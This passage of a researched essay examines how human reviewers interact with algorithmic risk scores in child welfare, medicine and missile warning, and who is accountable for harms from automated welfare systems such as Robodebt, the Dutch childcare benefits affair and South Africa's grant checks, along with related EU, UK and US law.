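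Having reviewers check only the cases the system flags can raise the share of correct answers they can wrongly overturn before review stops reducing total errors. Suppose the system flags 200 of the 1,000 cases, and these contain 60 of the 100 errors. A reviewer who corrects half of those 60 errors reaches that limit after overturning 30 of the 140 correct answers, or 21 percent. But nobody reviews the other 800 cases, which contain the remaining 40 errors.

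The formula treats all mistakes as equally bad. Suppose instead that the system's errors are all missed dangers, the reviewer's are all needless investigations, and a missed danger is ten times as bad. The limit is then ten times higher, or about 5 percent for the system with a 1 percent error rate.

### How caseworkers discuss a score

Few researchers have been able to listen to reviewers at work. For *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (2026), Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues analysed verbatim transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of child welfare workers discussed 207 reports of possible maltreatment and decided which ones to investigate. For a randomly assigned subset of the reports, the team could see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the child would be removed from home within two years. Teams were told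 to open the score only after an initial discussion and assessment.

When the score matched the team's view, the workers noted this and moved on. Eiermann and colleagues never saw a team question such a score. Workers found scores in the middle of the range useless. One said of a 12, "I don't know what that means." This was understandable, because the risk rose only moderately in the middle of the scale. Children with scores below 9 had less than a 5 percent chance of removal, compared with 35 percent for those with a score of 20. The screen also showed these percentages, but the workers discussed only the scores.

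Workers paid more attention to very high and very low scores, but usually explained away the ones they disagreed with. They said that the system relied too much on a family's history, gave too much weight to alcohol, or lacked context. It did lack context, since it used 460 items from past records and nothing from the new report. Other explanations were guesses, such as when some workers seemed to assume that the score included parents' criminal records, which it did not.

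Eiermann and colleagues found no significant association between the scores and the decisions. Only two decisions changed because of a score. In both cases, the team had planned not to investigate until it saw a score of 16 or 20.

The tool was new at the time, and the workers knew they were being filmed. The transcripts also end with the decision, so they cannot show whether the teams were right to ignore the scores. But if a team questions a score only when it disagrees with their own judgment, nobody looks for mistakes that the team and the system share.

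### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a similar score for the staff who screen calls to its child welfare hotline. A software fault gave the model some incorrect inputs, often zeros where a family had a record, so screeners sometimes saw a score that was too low or too high. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the scores that screeners saw with the correct ones to study what screeners do when a score is wrong.

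If the predicted risk of removal from home reached 18 out of 20, the system labelled the case a "mandatory" investigation, and a screener needed a supervisor's approval to close it. Screeners sent 66 percent of the labelled cases for investigation, but only 57 percent of those labelled by mistake.

Screeners responded more strongly to scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those that should have had a higher score, compared with about 30 percent of the rest. The extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile, since the county went on to provide services in more than half of the underrated cases that screeners investigated in this range, compared with 15 percent of the other cases.

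This does not show that screeners recognised the faulty scores. They had heard the call and could look up the family's records, so a screener who relied partly on that information would have investigated more of the cases scored too low without suspecting an error. Screeners still investigated most of the families mistakenly labelled "mandatory".

Rejecting a correctly calculated label could be the right decision, because the county wanted screeners to consider what the caller said, which the score left out. If the correctly calculated label were always right, then by the override formula the screeners' overrides would have reduced accuracy. They rejected 43 percent of the mistaken labels and 34 percent of all labels, and overriding at those rates improves accuracy only if more than about 40 percent of the labels are mistaken.

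De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that screeners could still see the original records and had learned to make these decisions before the score existed. Staff hired later would not have that experience and might be less able to work without the score.

### Trials of risk scores in child protection

Neither of these studies measured whether children were safer. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) did, in a randomised trial with 4,681 children in Colorado. Teams of about five workers could consult a risk score for some children but not others. Children whose teams had access to the score went on to have 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries.

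The teams with the score did not investigate more children overall, or more of those with high scores, but they seem to have chosen better among children with similar scores. Without the tool, top-scoring children whom teams decided not to investigate later suffered more harm than average, by about 0.6 standard deviations on an index of hospital visits. With the tool, the gap was about 0.1, though the evidence for this difference is fairly weak ($p = 0.07$).

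Meeting notes suggest that the score changed what teams discussed. Teams with access to it were more likely to mention family structure (by about 4 percentage points) and to use words about timing, such as "new" or "prior". Almost all of the benefit was in complicated cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty. A score may therefore help even if workers rarely defer to it. The score had less chance to help in Douglas County, because teams opened it after most of the discussion was over.

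The trial gives much weaker evidence that workers with the score did better than the score would have done alone. The law did not allow Grimon and Mills to let the algorithm decide, so they estimated what would have happened if the 30 percent of children with the highest scores had been investigated. Even under assumptions that favoured the algorithm, workers with the score did slightly better, but the difference could be due to chance. A clearer difference was that relying on the algorithm alone would have led to more Hispanic and low-income children being investigated than when workers decided without the score, with no sign that this would have prevented more harm.

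Other field studies have found different effects. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) describes a randomised evaluation of giving supervisors a risk score, covering 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County. With the score, supervisors arranged more services and foster care for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell.

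Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, found almost the opposite pattern in a large county in the western United States. The county's software could display scores in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones, which allowed a comparison across about 130,000 observations. Teams with the score investigated fewer low-risk cases, but their decisions about high-risk cases did not change. The effects were small and faded over time. Vaithianathan's research centre builds such tools, including the one in the Colorado trial, so a bias in favour of the tools is unlikely to explain these modest results.

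The effect of a score therefore seems to depend on the office that uses it. A county that buys a tool because of the Colorado results cannot assume it will get the same benefit.

### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output when other available information shows that it is wrong. It can lead people to miss a problem that the system failed to flag, or to act on a false warning. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students monitored instruments in a simple flight simulator, some with an automated aid. The aid failed to flag certain events that the instruments showed equally clearly to both groups. Students without the aid responded to 97 percent of these events, compared with 59 percent for students with it.

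Experience only partly protects reviewers from following wrong advice. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct rating about 80 percent of the time when the suggested rating was right and about 20 percent of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 percent and less than 50 percent.

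Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, in which people ignore good advice, often after seeing the system make a mistake. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe research in which people preferred human forecasts, for example of students' performance, even with clear evidence that the algorithm was more accurate. People were more willing to use the algorithm when they could adjust its output. Aversion may be more common in forecasting because even an excellent forecaster is often wrong, so people soon see the system fail.

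*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

The result depended on which was better to begin with. If people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46 standard deviations over the people alone. If the AI was better, adding a person reduced performance by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from the same set of experiments:

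| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying photographs of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

To reach 90 percent accuracy on the birds, people must have corrected at least 63 percent of the AI's errors. On the hotel reviews, they must have overturned at least 5 percent of its correct answers, and more if they also corrected some errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This fits the child protection studies, where workers knew about the current report, which the score left out.

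AI systems have improved considerably since 2023, so they probably now outperform humans on more of these tasks. The averages may therefore be too favourable to human review.

There is currently little reason to expect a breakdown of a risk score by input, on its own, to make reviewers appropriately sceptical. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor confidence levels significantly affected how well people and AI performed together. This result is an average across experiments, so explanations could have helped in some and misled people in others. Allegheny's score came without an explanation. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that a list of its inputs might have exposed the fault, or might have discouraged screeners from checking the original records. Grimon and Mills did not compare different ways of presenting the score and leave this question to future research.

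### Reviewing a more accurate system

In some tests of diagnosis, the system is now far more accurate than the doctors who might review it. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) compares the company's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians. Both worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83 percent of the time, and physicians with reference materials were right 36 percent of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 percent.

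A physician who always replaced the system's diagnosis with their own would reduce accuracy on the hard cases from 83 to 36 percent. More selective review could help, but rejecting a wrong diagnosis improves accuracy only if the physician then finds the right one. If physicians could do this in 36 percent of the cases the system got wrong, they would improve on the system's accuracy only if they replaced fewer than about 7 percent of its correct diagnoses. The 36 percent assumption is probably optimistic, because the cases the system gets wrong may be hard for people too.

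The comparison does not show who should make decisions in a hospital. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the comparison did not establish patient outcomes and that a hospital study is planned. Revell's *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (2026) makes clear that the physicians were generalists. Hospitals usually refer very hard cases to specialists.

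But if the advantage holds up on real patients, it will make little sense to have a generalist repeat the diagnosis. A reviewer could instead check the system's input data, since test results can be assigned to the wrong patient on a ward, which doesn't happen in the simulation. A nurse who is no better than the system at diagnosis may still notice that a blood result came from the patient in the next bed. A doctor also has to find out which treatment risks the patient will accept, which a correct diagnosis does not settle.

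When a doctor disagrees with the system, the hospital could require another test before anyone acts. If the doctor is wrong, the test would take some time and money, but the doctor's mistake would not replace a correct diagnosis with a wrong one.

### The 1983 missile alarm

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the alarm.

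Petrov had reasons from outside the system to doubt its warning. He expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, he knew the system was new and unreliable, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. He also had a few minutes to think and the authority to report a malfunction. An officer who knew only what was on the screen, or whose job was to pass on every warning, would have found it much harder to do the same.

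Petrov later said that he had been far from certain. If the launches had been real, the same reasoning would have delayed the Soviet response, so the outcome does not prove that his judgement was reliable. His doubt was reasonable partly because nuclear attacks are so rare that most alarms from even a good warning system will be false.

### Whether oversight rules give false reassurance

Many organisations require a human reviewer without ensuring the reviewer has the knowledge, time and authority that Petrov had. According to a commentary on the government technology site FedScoop, reviewers may lack the information, expertise, time or institutional support to challenge a system.

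Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and argues that people generally cannot do what these policies expect of them. Green also argues that the policies make faulty systems look acceptable, because officials can point to the reviewer instead of fixing the system, and that they let vendors and agencies blame the reviewer when something goes wrong. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and get public approval before adopting the algorithm.

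The child protection studies are partial counterevidence. In Allegheny County, screeners avoided some of the mistakes that wrong scores would have caused, and in Colorado, children had fewer injuries when workers had a score and full discretion over how to use it. So human review can sometimes work, at least when reviewers have information that the system lacks.

Defenders of human review can also argue that removing it could make matters worse, since an agency might keep the faulty system and act on every score. This is a good argument for keeping reviewers in a system already in use. It is weaker when an agency is deciding whether to adopt one, because the promise of human review may persuade officials to accept a system they would otherwise have rejected.

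Green's demand for evidence is reasonable because results vary so much between counties. The Colorado trial shows that an agency can meet it.

### Design choices with evidence behind them

Giving reviewers relevant information that the system lacks has some of the best support. The Colorado agency left current concerns out of the score, partly to emphasise that workers' diligence and expertise still mattered. Allegheny's screeners had the call and the original records. However, neither study compared reviewers with and without this extra information, so the evidence is indirect.

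Having people judge a case before they see the system's advice has experimental support. In a 2021 online experiment on choosing healthier ingredients for meals, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this and other ways of making people think before accepting AI advice. As a group, these methods reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, but participants liked them less. Judging first may also have a drawback, since teams in Douglas County that had already made up their minds rarely changed them. An agency could reduce this problem by requiring a second review whenever an extreme score conflicts with the first judgement, though none of these studies tested such a rule.

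A default can affect decisions more than advice does. *Child Maltreatment Investigations and Family Well-being* (Rittenhouse, Simon and Lacey, 2025) compares children just above and just below a threshold that made investigation the default. Those just above it had fewer injuries and more preventive care in the next two months. The investigations also made a parent more likely to go to jail. The comparison supports a default near that threshold but provides little evidence about lower-risk families.

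Working conditions may also affect reviewers' decisions. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite studies in which time pressure and complex tasks increased over-reliance, while making people accountable for their decisions reduced it. In the Colorado trial, larger teams achieved fairer results on some measures, but the agency had not assigned team sizes at random.

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend dividing the work in advance, so that the AI does only the parts it is clearly better at. This is sensible, but only three of the experiments they reviewed tried it, and the average gain of 0.22 standard deviations could be due to chance.

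An agency can test its own review process by recording the reviewer's first judgement, the score, the final decision and the eventual outcome. In Colorado, hospital records made it possible to track outcomes even for children whom nobody had investigated. With enough cases, the agency can estimate how many of the system's errors its reviewers correct and how many correct outputs they overturn. It would need to repeat the test whenever the system changes, because when a system makes fewer errors, fewer mistaken overrides are enough to cancel the benefit of review.

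## Who answers for an automated assessment

A reviewer who approves a wrong assessment is the easiest person to blame, but several other people usually helped to cause the error. Suppose a hospital's booking software removes every patient with a surgical risk above 8 percent from the list, as in the earlier example. A patient loses an operation because the records wrongly mention kidney disease. Everyone involved has a reasonable excuse:

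| Who | What they decided | Why they may not feel responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeons who supplied ratings | How much kidney disease adds to the risk | Their ratings were right for patients who have it |
| Company that built the program | How to combine the ratings | It told customers that a doctor should check each result |
| Hospital that bought it | The 8 percent threshold | The company had tested the program, and a doctor signs each refusal |
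| Doctor who signed | To refuse this operation | The hospital expected doctors to follow the program |
| Patient | Whether to appeal | The patient never saw the score or the wrong entry |

When many people contribute to a decision, it is hard to determine who is responsible for it. The political scientist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. Calling a medical program advisory can make the problem worse. The company that supplies the program can point out that a doctor made the decision, and the doctor can reply that nobody could have checked the program's reasoning in the few minutes available. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled.

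Answering for a mistake can mean explaining it, correcting it, paying for it or being punished for it, and these may fall to different people. The three cases below concern welfare payments. Only the Dutch case involved a risk score. The Australian and South African systems applied fixed rules to decide who owed money or qualified for it.

### Robodebt in Australia

From 2015, Australia's Department of Human Services used a scheme called Robodebt to recover supposed overpayments of benefits. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the official inquiry's description of the scheme as "a system of business rules"; the scheme did not use a learned model.

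The main rule was income averaging. The program took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, although benefits depended on what the person earned in each fortnight. Suppose someone had no income for half the year, claimed benefits, and then earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the other half. Averaging gives A$1,000 for every fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$100, the program calculates an overpayment of A$450 for each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. The person would receive a demand for A$5,850 despite owing nothing.

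According to The New Daily (2023), the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000, presumably including people who received demands but did not pay.

For most of the scheme, officials did not check a debt before the department demanded payment. People had to find payslips, sometimes years old, to prove the program wrong. Some won at a tribunal, but the department did not appeal, so no higher court ruled on whether averaging was lawful, and the department kept using it. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary of the inquiry published by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, lists four bodies that failed to hinder the scheme, including the tribunal and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against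 the government. The department stopped raising debts from averaging alone in November 2019, when a test case in the Federal Court established that such a debt was unlawful.

The prime minister apologised in June 2020. The government settled a class action that year for A$1.2 billion, mostly in refunds and cancelled debts, with A$112 million in compensation. In 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations and referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission.

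Individuals faced fewer consequences. SBS's *Human services officials breached code of conduct over robodebt, taskforce finds* reports that 12 current and former public servants had broken the code of conduct 97 times. Kathryn Campbell, the department's former head, committed 12 of the breaches. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* found that two of the six people referred to it had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had misled officials preparing the proposal for Cabinet in 2015, and Serena Wilson had misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission did not refer either to prosecutors because key admissions could not be used in a criminal court. Information Age's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in robodebt rollout* reports that it cleared the other four, including Campbell and the former prime minister Scott Morrison.

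Both corruption findings were for deceiving other officials. An official who had honestly implemented the same unlawful rule would not have been corrupt in this sense, however many people the rule harmed.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority used a learned model to give applications for childcare benefit a risk score from 0 to 1. The model was trained on past applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The authority sent the highest-scoring applications to an official to check. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that the official received no information about why an application had scored highly.

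The system was advisory, and the model caused only part of the harm. A separate fraud team stopped payments to whole groups of parents because it suspected the agency that arranged their childcare. The authority also took an all-or-nothing view of the law. A parent who had received €10,000 for the year and could not prove payment of a €100 contribution might have to repay the full €10,000. Officials labelled many parents as deliberate or grossly negligent offenders, which denied those parents an affordable repayment plan. Choosing parents for checks at random would have prevented the model's discrimination, but those who failed a check would have faced the same demands.

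The government has recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. Some lost their homes or jobs. Court review did little to help them, because the country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing approach until October 2019. Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, advised in 2017 that the authority had treated one group of parents wrongly and should compensate them, but her superiors did not follow her advice.

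In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published *Unprecedented Injustice*, which criticised ministers, officials, parliament and the courts. The government resigned the next month, though Mark Rutte remained prime minister after the following election. Prosecutors decided not to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority. The Dutch data protection authority later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data. The fine in effect moved public money from one part of the state to another. The report's wide criticism was fair, but it left no single person or office responsible for the whole chain.

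### South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant

South Africa introduced the grant in May 2020 for working-age adults without enough money to live on. It now pays R370 (about US$23) a month to around 8 million people. In Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), the legal scholar Mark Gaffley explains that the system automatically checked incomes against bank accounts and government databases. The checks followed simple rules, and neither Gaffley nor the court judgment describes a learned model.

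An applicant failed the bank check if more than R624 entered their account in a month. Someone who received R700 on behalf of a neighbour without an account would therefore be treated as too well off. The other check rejected people who appeared in databases of taxpayers, students on state aid or people with unemployment insurance, even if the entries were out of date. When the two checks disagreed, the bank check took precedence.

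*Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025), the High Court judgment on the system, cites a 2021 estimate that the system falsely rejected 35 percent of eligible claimants, or about 4.5 million of 13 million people. The unemployment data were one to two years old, so the estimate relies on assumptions about how quickly people lose and find jobs.

Between March and April 2022, when new rules made applications online-only and lowered the income limit, approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. Applications also fell, from 15.8 million to 8.1 million, so the share approved stayed at about 69 percent. Almost all of the drop in approvals came from people who did not apply, and an audit of rejected applications alone would have missed them.

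Applicants could appeal, but only online and without submitting new evidence, so a person with a misleading bank deposit could not send in proof of what it was for. The state conceded in court that this process was too narrow.

Twala held that the online-only rule, both automated checks and the ban on new evidence were unconstitutional. He agreed that a large grant needs safeguards against fraud, but found that the government was using these to reduce the number of recipients and save money. The social security agency had argued that applicants should keep their entries in government databases up to date, which Twala called absurd because the databases belong to the government. He also criticised the department and the agency for leaving most of their defence to the Treasury, which had no power to set the rules. He did not penalise any individual, but ordered the government to allow applications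 at the agency's offices, to accept new evidence on appeal, and to produce plans within four months for fixing late payments and raising the grant.

The government appealed. GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant* reports the government's warning that expanding the grant as ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 and reserved judgment. *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that the court had not ruled by 25 November. A ruling for the state could restore the checks without showing that they were accurate, since a court may find a crude check lawful.

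### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 assigns separate duties to the builder and the user of a system, which should make it harder for either to blame the other. Its strictest duties cover "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists stand-alone uses, such as assessing people for credit or public benefits, and Annex I covers AI in products that already need safety approval, including many medical devices.

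The builder of a high-risk system must look for risks and reduce them throughout the system's life (Article 9), and design it to record its operation automatically (Article 12). Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of the danger of automation bias, especially when the system gives recommendations. The organisation using the system must choose reviewers with the necessary training and authority, and keep the records for at least six months.

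Article 14 deals with a real problem, but the experiments on reviewers give little reason to think that awareness is enough. A builder could comply by adding a warning to the manual, even if the hospital gives its doctors only four minutes per case.

The Act would also probably not cover some of the systems that have done the most harm, including Robodebt and the South African checks, because its definition of AI excludes programs that only carry out rules written entirely by people. It is less clear whether the Act covers a fuzzy system with expert-written rules, because the definition does include some programs that draw inferences from encoded knowledge.

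Some advisory systems may also avoid these duties. An Annex III system is exempt if it does not materially influence decisions, for example because it only does preparatory work, unless it profiles people. The rules for AI used as a safety component, for example in a power network, changed in 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that whether a system counts as a safety component depends on the purpose the builder intends, and that systems meant solely for "user assistance" do not count. A builder who describes a program as an aid to operators therefore has a better chance of avoiding the duties, even if operators come to rely on it.

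### Whether to delay the duties

Regulation 2026/1744 also postponed most of the high-risk duties. It came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The legal guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* gives the delay as 16 months for Annex III uses and 12 months for Annex I products. The duties for stand-alone systems will therefore start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for products will start on 2 August 2028.

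The official reason for the delay is that the technical standards and the national bodies that would supervise the checks were late. Without standards, a company that has to show "appropriate" accuracy must guess what a regulator will accept. A large firm can pay lawyers to advise it, but a small one may give up on a useful product. Delay can also protect the people being assessed if agencies would otherwise abandon tools that work, like the child protection score in the Colorado trial.

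The case against delay is that people will bear the harm from faulty systems for another 16 months. The delay also lets more systems avoid the duties, because the Act largely exempts those already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design changes significantly. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make existing systems comply. Companies gained nothing by preparing for the original date, and others may now wait to see if the date moves again.

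Both sides are partly right, because some duties depend on standards more than others. Postponing a formal conformity check makes sense because nobody yet knows how to carry one out. But a benefits agency can record which score an official saw, or compare a sample of scores with later outcomes, without a European standard. The EU could have kept those duties on the original timetable.

The same regulation weakened a duty on training. Organisations previously had to ensure their staff understood AI well enough, and now only have to take measures to support that understanding. The regulation also made bias audits easier by letting organisations that use high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect bias.

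### Scores that somebody else relies on

European data protection law already applies to automated assessments, whether they use simple rules or learned models. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions exist for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law, but these still require safeguards. For contracts and consent, the safeguards include the right to have a person intervene and to contest the decision.

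A system that only advises can still fall under Article 22 of the GDPR. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on this in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a low score. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the rules would not have applied to SCHUFA, and the bank could not have explained a calculation it had never seen.

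The ruling makes the builder of an influential score answerable along with its user, but leaves open how much influence is enough. A bank that refuses nearly everyone with a low score clearly relies on it. The Douglas County teams probably did not rely on the score, since they changed only two decisions because of it.

In February 2025 the court decided what people can learn about such a score. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how Dun & Bradstreet had used her data. Giving her a complicated formula would not be enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result could help. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give it to a court or regulator,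 which then decides what the customer may see. A company therefore can't end a dispute by claiming secrecy, but customers still have to bring the dispute themselves.

### United Kingdom law since February 2026

The UK replaced its version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026. For most personal data, organisations may now make significant decisions automatically without meeting one of the three exceptions, although stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. Article 22C requires organisations to tell people about such decisions and let them respond, contest the result and get a person to intervene.

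These safeguards apply when there is no "meaningful human involvement". An official who approves every output without reading the file should not count. But the organisation is the first to decide whether its reviewers are meaningfully involved, and it has an obvious reason to decide that they are. A person who disagrees may need to know how long the reviewer spent on the case and how often reviewers reject the system's output, and few people outside the organisation can find this out.

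Public law may cover officials who take part in the decision. In a 1976 dispute over schools in Tameside, near Manchester, the House of Lords asked whether the minister had taken reasonable steps to obtain the information needed to decide correctly. Courts now treat this as a general duty on public decision-makers. The duty arguably extends to computer advice, because it concerns what the official knew, regardless of who or what supplied the advice. If so, an official who relies on a risk score would have to ask what it leaves out and how often it is wrong for people like the one being assessed.

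A 2020 Court of Appeal decision on facial recognition supports this argument, though it rested on equality law. South Wales Police had never checked whether its software was biased by race or sex, partly because the manufacturer would not disclose the details. The court held that the manufacturer's secrecy did not excuse the force from its own duty to find out.

The Tameside duty does not bind private companies, and judges intervene only if no reasonable authority would have considered the inquiries sufficient. An official who read a competent validation report would probably meet the standard even if the report was mistaken. Still, the duty makes the person who signs answerable for the inquiries behind the decision, a responsibility that a system's advisory status otherwise tends to remove.

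### United States rules

The United States regulates automated assessments mainly by sector. Federal credit law requires lenders to give specific reasons for refusing an application, whether or not they used a model. An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, M-25-21, covers federal agencies' use of AI as a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, whether or not a human oversees it. Agencies must test such systems before use, monitor them and, where appropriate, give affected people a way to appeal. An agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements, and the memorandum does not bind state governments or private companies.

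American law sometimes applies lighter rules to software that only advises a human decision-maker. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software for doctors from regulation as a medical device if the doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations. In the same year, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a judge to consider a COMPAS score at sentencing, although the defendant could not see how the company had calculated it. The court allowed this partly because the score did not determine the sentence, and it required written warnings about the score's limits. Neither rule requires evidence that the doctor or judge can tell in practice when the software is wrong.

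### What the remedies can do

Victims have won compensation through liability claims, usually late. The first Robodebt settlement came five years after the scheme began. Michigan used a computer system to detect unemployment fraud and wrongly accused tens of thousands of people between 2013 and 2015. A state review of about 22,000 of the system's fully automated decisions found that 93 percent were wrong. The state's supreme court ruled in 2022 that victims could sue for damages, and they later received a US$20 million settlement. Taxpayers paid in both cases, so the officials who chose the systems may not have worried about paying. There is little direct evidence that liability makes agencies test their systems better.

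Private developers of these systems face more legal risk. A revised EU directive on product liability, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, covers software and makes it easier to prove a defect in a complex product. It applies to injury and property damage, so it could help a patient harmed by a faulty program but not someone wrongly refused a benefit.

**An appeal to a person** can correct a mistake that nobody else would find, such as the wrong entry about kidney disease. It works only if that person can consider new evidence, which the South African rules did not allow. It also corrects only the decisions that people appeal. If a system makes 10,000 wrong decisions and 5 percent of those affected appeal, 9,500 mistakes remain even if every appeal succeeds. Similar mistakes can go uncorrected when an agency treats each successful appeal as an isolated case,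 as happened with Robodebt's tribunal rulings. Requiring the agency to look for similar cases after every successful appeal would correct more errors, though none of the three countries tested such a rule.

**Incident reporting** is long established in aviation, where pilots report near misses and investigators look for shared causes. The AI Act will require builders of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, generally within 15 days. The aviation comparison is weaker for risk scores because a pilot usually notices a near miss, while an official who wrongly refuses a benefit may never hear about the consequences. Reporting would probably work better for software faults like the one in Allegheny County, where staff could compare the wrong scores with correct ones.

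**Outside audit** has better evidence behind it. Independent researchers showed that the first Epic sepsis model missed most cases, and the Dutch data protection authority established how the tax authority had used nationality. But auditors need the power to get honest answers. Wilson misled the Ombudsman about Robodebt, and the department hired the consultancy PwC to help fix the scheme's problems, but PwC never completed its draft report. Requiring audits by law may also achieve little without enforcement. New York City requires annual bias audits of automated hiring tools, but when Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers in 2024, they found published audits from only 18. Some of the others may not have used tools covered by the law, but outsiders had no way to tell.

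**Bans** are the surest way to stop a particular harm. The department stopped raising false Robodebt debts from averaging when it gave up the method. The AI Act already prohibits predicting, solely from profiling or personality traits, that a person will commit a crime. But a ban also removes any benefit, and a general ban on child protection scores would have ruled out the one in the Colorado trial. A narrower ban can preserve the benefit. The Dutch authority could have stopped using citizenship as an input and kept checking applications, although it would also have needed to test whether other inputs, such as income or address, had the same effect.
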